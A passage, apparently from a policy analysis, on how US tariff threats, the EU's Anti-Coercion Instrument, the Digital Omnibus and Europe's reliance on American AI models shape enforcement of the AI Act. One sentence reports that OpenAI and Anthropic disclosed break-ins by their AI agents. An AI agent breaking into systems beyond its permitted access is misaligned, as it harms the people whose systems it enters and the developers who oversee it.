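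Washington has also put pressure on European companies and individuals. In December 2025 the Trade Representative's office warned that it could impose fees or restrictions on foreign services. It named European companies that benefit from access to the American market, including Mistral AI, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*. A week later the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, including the former commissioner Thierry Breton, and accused them of pressing American platforms to censor Americans. Visa bans might make individual officials more cautious about signing decisions, though they don't harm trade.

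The sharpest threat came after the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act on 23 July 2026. The next day Trump wrote that he would "immediately initiate" a Section 301 investigation and expected a substantial tariff, according to Geo News' *Trump says EU to pay 'very big price' for Google fine* (2026). He also demanded that the EU reverse the penalties.

Four months later, Trump apparently still hadn't opened the investigation. *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026), a Townhall opinion article of 28 November, urged him to begin it formally. This fits his record of carrying out some tariff threats and retreating from others, which Mason notes in *Trump threatens fresh EU tariffs after $1 billion Google antitrust fine*.

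Even an uncertain tariff threat can be worth taking seriously when the potential losses are much larger than the fine at stake. The EU sold the United States about €530 billion of goods in 2024, so one extra percentage point of tariff would mean about €5.3 billion a year in duties if sales stayed the same, roughly 20 times the maximum fine for Northgate. American importers would pay the duties, but European exporters would have to cut their prices or lose sales. The Commission would gain more than the fine itself, however, because penalizing Northgate could make a dozen other developers more careful.

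Tariff threats also work badly if giving in doesn't remove them. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that Trump had imposed under emergency powers, and in March his administration opened Section 301 investigations into industrial overcapacity and forced labour, according to Wiley Rein's *Administration Announces New Section 301 Investigations Into Structural Excess Capacity*. Those investigations led to a 10% tariff on EU goods in July and a proposal on 25 November to raise it to 15%, according to Digi24's *Reacția UE, după ce administrația Trump a propus aplicarea unei taxe vamale*. Neither the tariff nor the proposed increase is related to digital rules. If the Commission dropped a case against OpenAI to avoid a tariff, the EU could easily face the same tariff on other grounds.

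### The complaint of discrimination

Trump's July post listed amounts he said Europe had taken from American companies, including $15 billion from Apple and more than $18 billion from Google, according to *Europe Has Been Cashing in on American Tech* (2026), an article on the partisan conservative site RedState. Most of Apple's total seems to be the €13 billion in back taxes that the EU's Court of Justice ordered the company to pay Ireland in 2024, in a case about Irish tax arrangements rather than digital rules.

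Townhall quotes Benjamin Haddad, France's Europe minister, describing a Google fine of about $5 billion as "a new revenue stream". If he meant it seriously, he was treating the fine as a way to raise money, which is roughly what Trump accuses the EU of doing.

The US Justice Department makes a different objection, that the EU regulates companies outside its jurisdiction. In September 2026 it applied to support Elon Musk's X in court against a €120 million fine under the Digital Services Act, according to Lee's *US government seeks to join Elon Musk in challenge against EU’s fine*. The Commission replies to both complaints that its laws don't target any nationality. European regulators have also fined Chinese-owned TikTok €345 million and €530 million over privacy, as RedState itself reports, though Meta's largest privacy fine was €1.2 billion.

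The text of the AI Act supports the Commission, since the threshold of 10^25 operations applies equally to Mistral and OpenAI. The rules mostly affect American companies because they have trained most of the models above that threshold.

The Commission could still enforce a neutral law unfairly. OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed break-ins by their agents, so the Commission has a good reason to look at them first. But several Chinese developers had apparently published no summary of their training data by August. If the Commission fined the two American companies and left the Chinese ones alone, the complaint of discrimination would be much more persuasive.

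### The Anti-Coercion Instrument

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675* (2023), known as the Anti-Coercion Instrument, defines economic coercion as another country applying or threatening a measure affecting trade or investment in order to make the EU or a member state change a decision. A threat of tariffs unless the EU reverses a fine closely fits this definition. The EU must also consider whether the other country has a legitimate, internationally recognised concern, so the argument about discrimination would matter here as well.

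Suppose the Commission fines Northgate and Trump imposes a tariff until the fine is gone. The EU would respond in stages:

1. The Commission examines the tariff, normally for no more than four months.
2. The member states, voting in the Council, decide whether it is coercion. They need a qualified majority, which means at least 15 of the 27 countries with 65% of the EU's population. This normally takes up to ten weeks.
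3. The Commission asks Washington to stop and negotiates. It normally has up to six months to judge whether countermeasures are justified.
4. The Commission adopts countermeasures under a procedure that gives member states another vote. They normally take effect within three months.

The process could take about 15 months, although every stage can be shorter. If Trump only threatens a tariff, the EU can prepare countermeasures but can't apply them until he imposes the tariff. The countermeasures must also be proportionate and not exceed the injury to the EU.

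Besides imposing tariffs, the EU could retaliate by restricting trade in goods and services, according to Associated Press (2026), and by limiting foreign investment and intellectual property rights, according to The Parliament's *As Trump ramps up 'coercive' push for Greenland*. In principle, it could therefore respond to a tariff on cars by restricting American AI services, but its own businesses would lose those services.

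The EU has never used its Anti-Coercion Instrument. The best opportunity to use it came in January 2026, when Trump threatened eight European countries, six of them in the EU, with tariffs because they opposed an American takeover of Greenland. The tariffs would have started at 10% in February and risen to 25% in June. Bruegel (2026), a Brussels think tank, found it "difficult to think of a clearer case of economic coercion". The European Parliament called for the instrument to be used, and the Commission was ready to revive €93 billion of ordinary retaliatory tariffs that it had suspended after the Turnberry deal, according to Baker McKenzie.

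A diplomat told The Parliament that France, Spain, Poland, Slovakia and Germany would support using the instrument, while Italy, the Netherlands, Romania and the Baltic states were more sceptical. The five supporters have about 54% of the EU's population, and they needed another 11% and ten more countries. Trump withdrew the threat before anyone had to vote. It's hard to know how much the prospect of retaliation influenced him, since he was also negotiating with NATO's secretary general.

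GTPO's *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, a policy paper by Lukas Schaupp, attributes the reluctance partly to the uneven effects of coercion across the EU. It examines 27 cases since 2016 in which other countries put economic pressure on EU members. At most seven members were directly targeted or especially exposed in any one case, and 12 don't appear in the data at all. A government has little reason to join a trade war when only other countries' exporters are at risk. A tariff on all EU goods would affect more countries, but unevenly, because Germany, Ireland and Italy sell much more to the United States than Greece or Bulgaria does.

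Schaupp wants the Commission to decide whether coercion has taken place and the member states to keep control over the response. *Europe needs new trade tools* (Zurstrassen and Schaupp, 2026) argues that the real constraint is political. That is probably right, though a procedure that lets hesitant governments block the process at the second stage makes the political problem worse.

France and Germany proposed a faster tool in October, according to Atlantic Council's *A French-German non-paper could be a turning point in EU trade defense* (2026). Under their plan, the Commission could start countermeasures unless a qualified majority of member states blocked them (Denar, *Европската Унија разгледува нов трговски инструмент против Кина*). Opponents could not have blocked countermeasures over Greenland under this rule. Member states with 54% of the EU's population were in favour, so opponents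 would have represented at most 46%, well short of the 65% required. The plan is mainly aimed at China, and the Commission intended to present its own proposal on 9 December.

The EU can also withdraw the concessions it made to Washington at Turnberry. Gaveas (2026), in *Κομισιόν προς ΗΠΑ*, describes safeguard clauses that the European Parliament secured in case the United States breaks its side of the deal. These clauses would be useful against a tariff above the 15% cap, but less useful against the one proposed in November, which stays within the cap.

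### Did pressure change the AI Act?

The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 is the best test of whether American pressure has weakened the EU's AI rules. Its main change was to postpone the rules for high-risk systems by 12 to 16 months. The Legal 500 describes several smaller concessions. Developers of generative AI systems already on the market got four more months, until 2 December 2026, to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. Small and medium-sized companies got simpler paperwork and lower caps on fines.

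The Omnibus also made the Act stricter. From 2 December 2026, the Act bans AI systems that create child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A developer can break the ban even if it didn't design its system for this, if such material was foreseeable and the developer lacked adequate safeguards. The AI Office also gained exclusive authority over many AI systems whose developer made the underlying model. Northgate's own chatbot, built on Juniper, would normally come under the AI Office instead of 27 national regulators.

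The Omnibus kept the 10^25 threshold and the main duties for providers of general-purpose AI models. It also didn't delay the Commission's power to fine those providers, which began nine days after Trump's threat over the Google fine.

The rules for the most powerful models are the part of the AI Act that falls most heavily on American developers, and they barely changed. The postponed rules affect banks, employers and makers of medical devices, many of them European. This pattern is hard to explain if American pressure was the main cause of the postponement.

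There are better explanations for the delay:

- **Late standards.** European standards bodies missed their 2025 deadline for the technical standards that companies would use to show that high-risk systems comply. The Omnibus's recitals give this reason, along with delays in setting up national authorities.
- **European companies.** In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. They wanted it to cover general-purpose models too, and the Commission refused that part.
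- **The competitiveness agenda.** Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, warned in September 2024 that regulation was holding back Europe's technology companies. Trump hadn't yet been re-elected. The Commission has since simplified laws on many other subjects, including companies' sustainability reports.

The late standards best explain why the EU postponed the high-risk rules, but they can't explain the lighter paperwork for smaller companies, which fits the competitiveness agenda better.

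American pressure may still have contributed. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that the Commission had been discussing changes to the AI Act with the Trump administration. On 11 February that year, the Commission had announced that it would withdraw a proposed law making it easier to sue over harm from AI. Vice-President JD Vance attacked European regulation at a summit in Paris the same day. The Commission said it was withdrawing the proposal because governments and the Parliament were unlikely to agree on it. Vance's speech can't have caused the withdrawal, because the Commission had prepared its announcement before he spoke, but officials already knew what the new administration thought.

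Pressure could affect enforcement more easily than the Act itself, because changing the Act takes a vote and leaves a public record, while the Commission can avoid a quarrel by investigating more slowly. Bloomberg warns that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could increase tensions with Washington. The Commission might delay them until January, which is also the earliest that the tariff proposed in November is likely to take effect, though nothing public connects the two. The fines on Google and X suggest that the Commission will eventually act against American companies despite threats, but both cases involved other laws that it had been enforcing for longer.

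### What Europe would lose without American models

Nagrath estimates that American chatbots get more than 95% of European chatbot traffic, which suggests near-total dependence. Europe also relies heavily on American companies for cloud computing. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, estimated in July 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 70% of the European cloud market. European providers had 15%, down from 29% in 2017.

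These shares measure what Europeans use and don't show how much they need it. According to Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, 20% of EU companies with at least ten employees used AI in 2025. The other 80% would lose little at first if every American model disappeared, although some of their staff probably use chatbots without telling their employer. The share of companies using AI was 13.5% a year earlier, so dependence is growing quickly.

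Europe's dependence on American models weakens the Commission more when it acts against several developers at once. If the Commission withdrew only Juniper, the Lyon firm that builds hospital software on that model could switch to another American one after repeating its tests and rewriting some software. But if all the American developers refused the same rule, the Commission could hardly remove every good model at once.

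Dependence is more dangerous in a dispute with the US government, which can restrict all American developers at the same time. Under the June directive, a European bank that had moved its customer service to Fable 5 on Thursday would have lost the model on Friday night, and the Commission had no power to restore it. The directive wasn't aimed at Europe, since American customers lost the model too. But European customers can't vote in American elections or easily get help from a member of Congress.

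Europe has also had trouble getting access to the strongest models for cyber defence. Anthropic revealed Mythos in April 2026, and the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Mythos 5 only by September. During those months American companies could search their systems for flaws with a tool the agency lacked. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand access to a model to check whether the developer is complying, but it can't make a developer supply one so that European officials can protect their own networks.

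After the June cut-off, Austria wanted to attract Anthropic to Europe. The Commission's longer-term plan is to build more computing capacity in Europe, mainly through the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act. When the Commission first announced the act in April 2025, it aimed to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. The proposal is part of the Tech Sovereignty Package, which Townhall criticises as a way to prop up European competitors.

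More data centres would help European developers train and run models at home, but most of those centres would need Nvidia chips. In the 2025 trade statement, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips. Its plan to become independent of American cloud companies may therefore increase its reliance on Nvidia.

Another part of the package, the Chips Act 2.0, would let public buyers consider security of supply when choosing between offers. European Law Blog objects that the draft never lets this criterion decide who wins a contract. Such a rule is unlikely to move many customers from American to European suppliers.

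### Mistral and open-weight models

Mistral is the obvious European substitute, but it is much smaller than its American rivals. It raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, about as much as Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in an average month of 2026. Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models. When it released Mistral Large 3 in December 2025, it reported that the model ranked second on the LMArena leaderboard among open-weight models that don't reason step by step. That was a respectable result, but the category is narrow and the ranking is now a year old.

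The best Chinese models are closer to the frontier, 2.7% behind Anthropic's in Stanford HAI's March comparison. Many of them have open weights, so the Lyon firm could run one on its own servers, where neither Beijing nor Washington could switch it off. The firm would still depend on a Chinese laboratory for the next version, and it would have to check the current one for security flaws itself. Some hospitals might refuse to use a Chinese model.

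A small gap in performance can matter a lot for some tasks. If Juniper answers 95% of a hospital's questions correctly and the substitute answers 90%, the substitute makes twice as many mistakes. The difference would hardly matter for summarising meetings, but a slightly weaker model used to find software flaws before criminals do may miss the one that gets exploited.

Customers can prepare for a cut-off more cheaply than governments can. The Lyon firm could test its software with an open-weight model every few months and keep a copy of the model ready. Its product would be worse during a cut-off, but the hospitals could still use it. If many companies did this, an American restriction would do less damage, and the Commission would have less to fear from a dispute with Washington.

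### ASML

Europe controls the supply of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which the AI industry needs to print the most advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML is their only maker. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them with ASML's machines. If the Netherlands stopped new deliveries, the world's supply of AI chips would grow more slowly.

The threat would be hard to use. Machines already in Taiwan would keep working, so chipmakers might not feel a shortage for a year or more. ASML could hurt them sooner by withholding repairs and spare parts. But Europe's own data centres need the same chips, and ASML would lose much of its revenue. Washington could also respond by blocking the export of the light sources for these machines, which ASML's subsidiary makes in San Diego.

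Withholding ASML's machines would also be politically difficult. The Dutch government issues the company's export licences, and in January the Netherlands was among the countries doubtful about using the Anti-Coercion Instrument, which can include limits on exports. Withholding the machines might deter a long American embargo on chips or models, in which both sides would face serious damage. But it is a poor response to a sudden shutdown, since Fable 5 was available again before a missing machine would have delayed any chip production.

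### The renewed push for a global agreement

After Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, the EU renewed its push for a global agreement on AI safety. Uuk, summarising a Financial Times report, writes that Brussels hopes a weaker Trump and voters' anger at technology companies will make an agreement more likely. Von der Leyen sees working with Congress as a chance to discuss the issue but expects it to take time. Virkkunen is raising the issue in the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. She argues that incidents like the Hugging Face attack often cross borders and are likely to happen again.

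A common standard would remove much of the reason for the trade dispute. If American law required Northgate to run the same tests as the AI Act does, Trump would find it harder to present a European fine for skipping them as an attack on American business. Developers would also have less reason to fear that being careful would put them behind their competitors. The non-profits behind the open letter on enforcement want EU leaders to support Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI.

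The elections give the EU only limited help, because Trump still negotiates for the United States, and his administration rejected global governance of AI in February. Even if he signed a treaty, approval would take two-thirds of the Senate, so the Democrats would need 11 Republican votes. Congress could pass a law resembling the EU's rules without an agreement, but Trump could veto it.

Trade policy didn't soften after the elections either. The proposal for a 15% tariff came only three weeks later. Bernd Lange, who chairs the European Parliament's trade committee, concluded that anyone who had expected things to calm down was wrong, according to Digi24. IEP@BU's *Trump’s Tariffs Are About Power, Not Trade* argues that American hostility to European regulation would outlast Trump because both parties want to win the technological competition with China. That may be too pessimistic about AI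 safety, since many Democrats in Congress want binding rules too.

The EU also has limited control over where the talks take place. The United States chairs the G7 in 2027, so Trump's officials will have a large say in whether AI safety is on the agenda.
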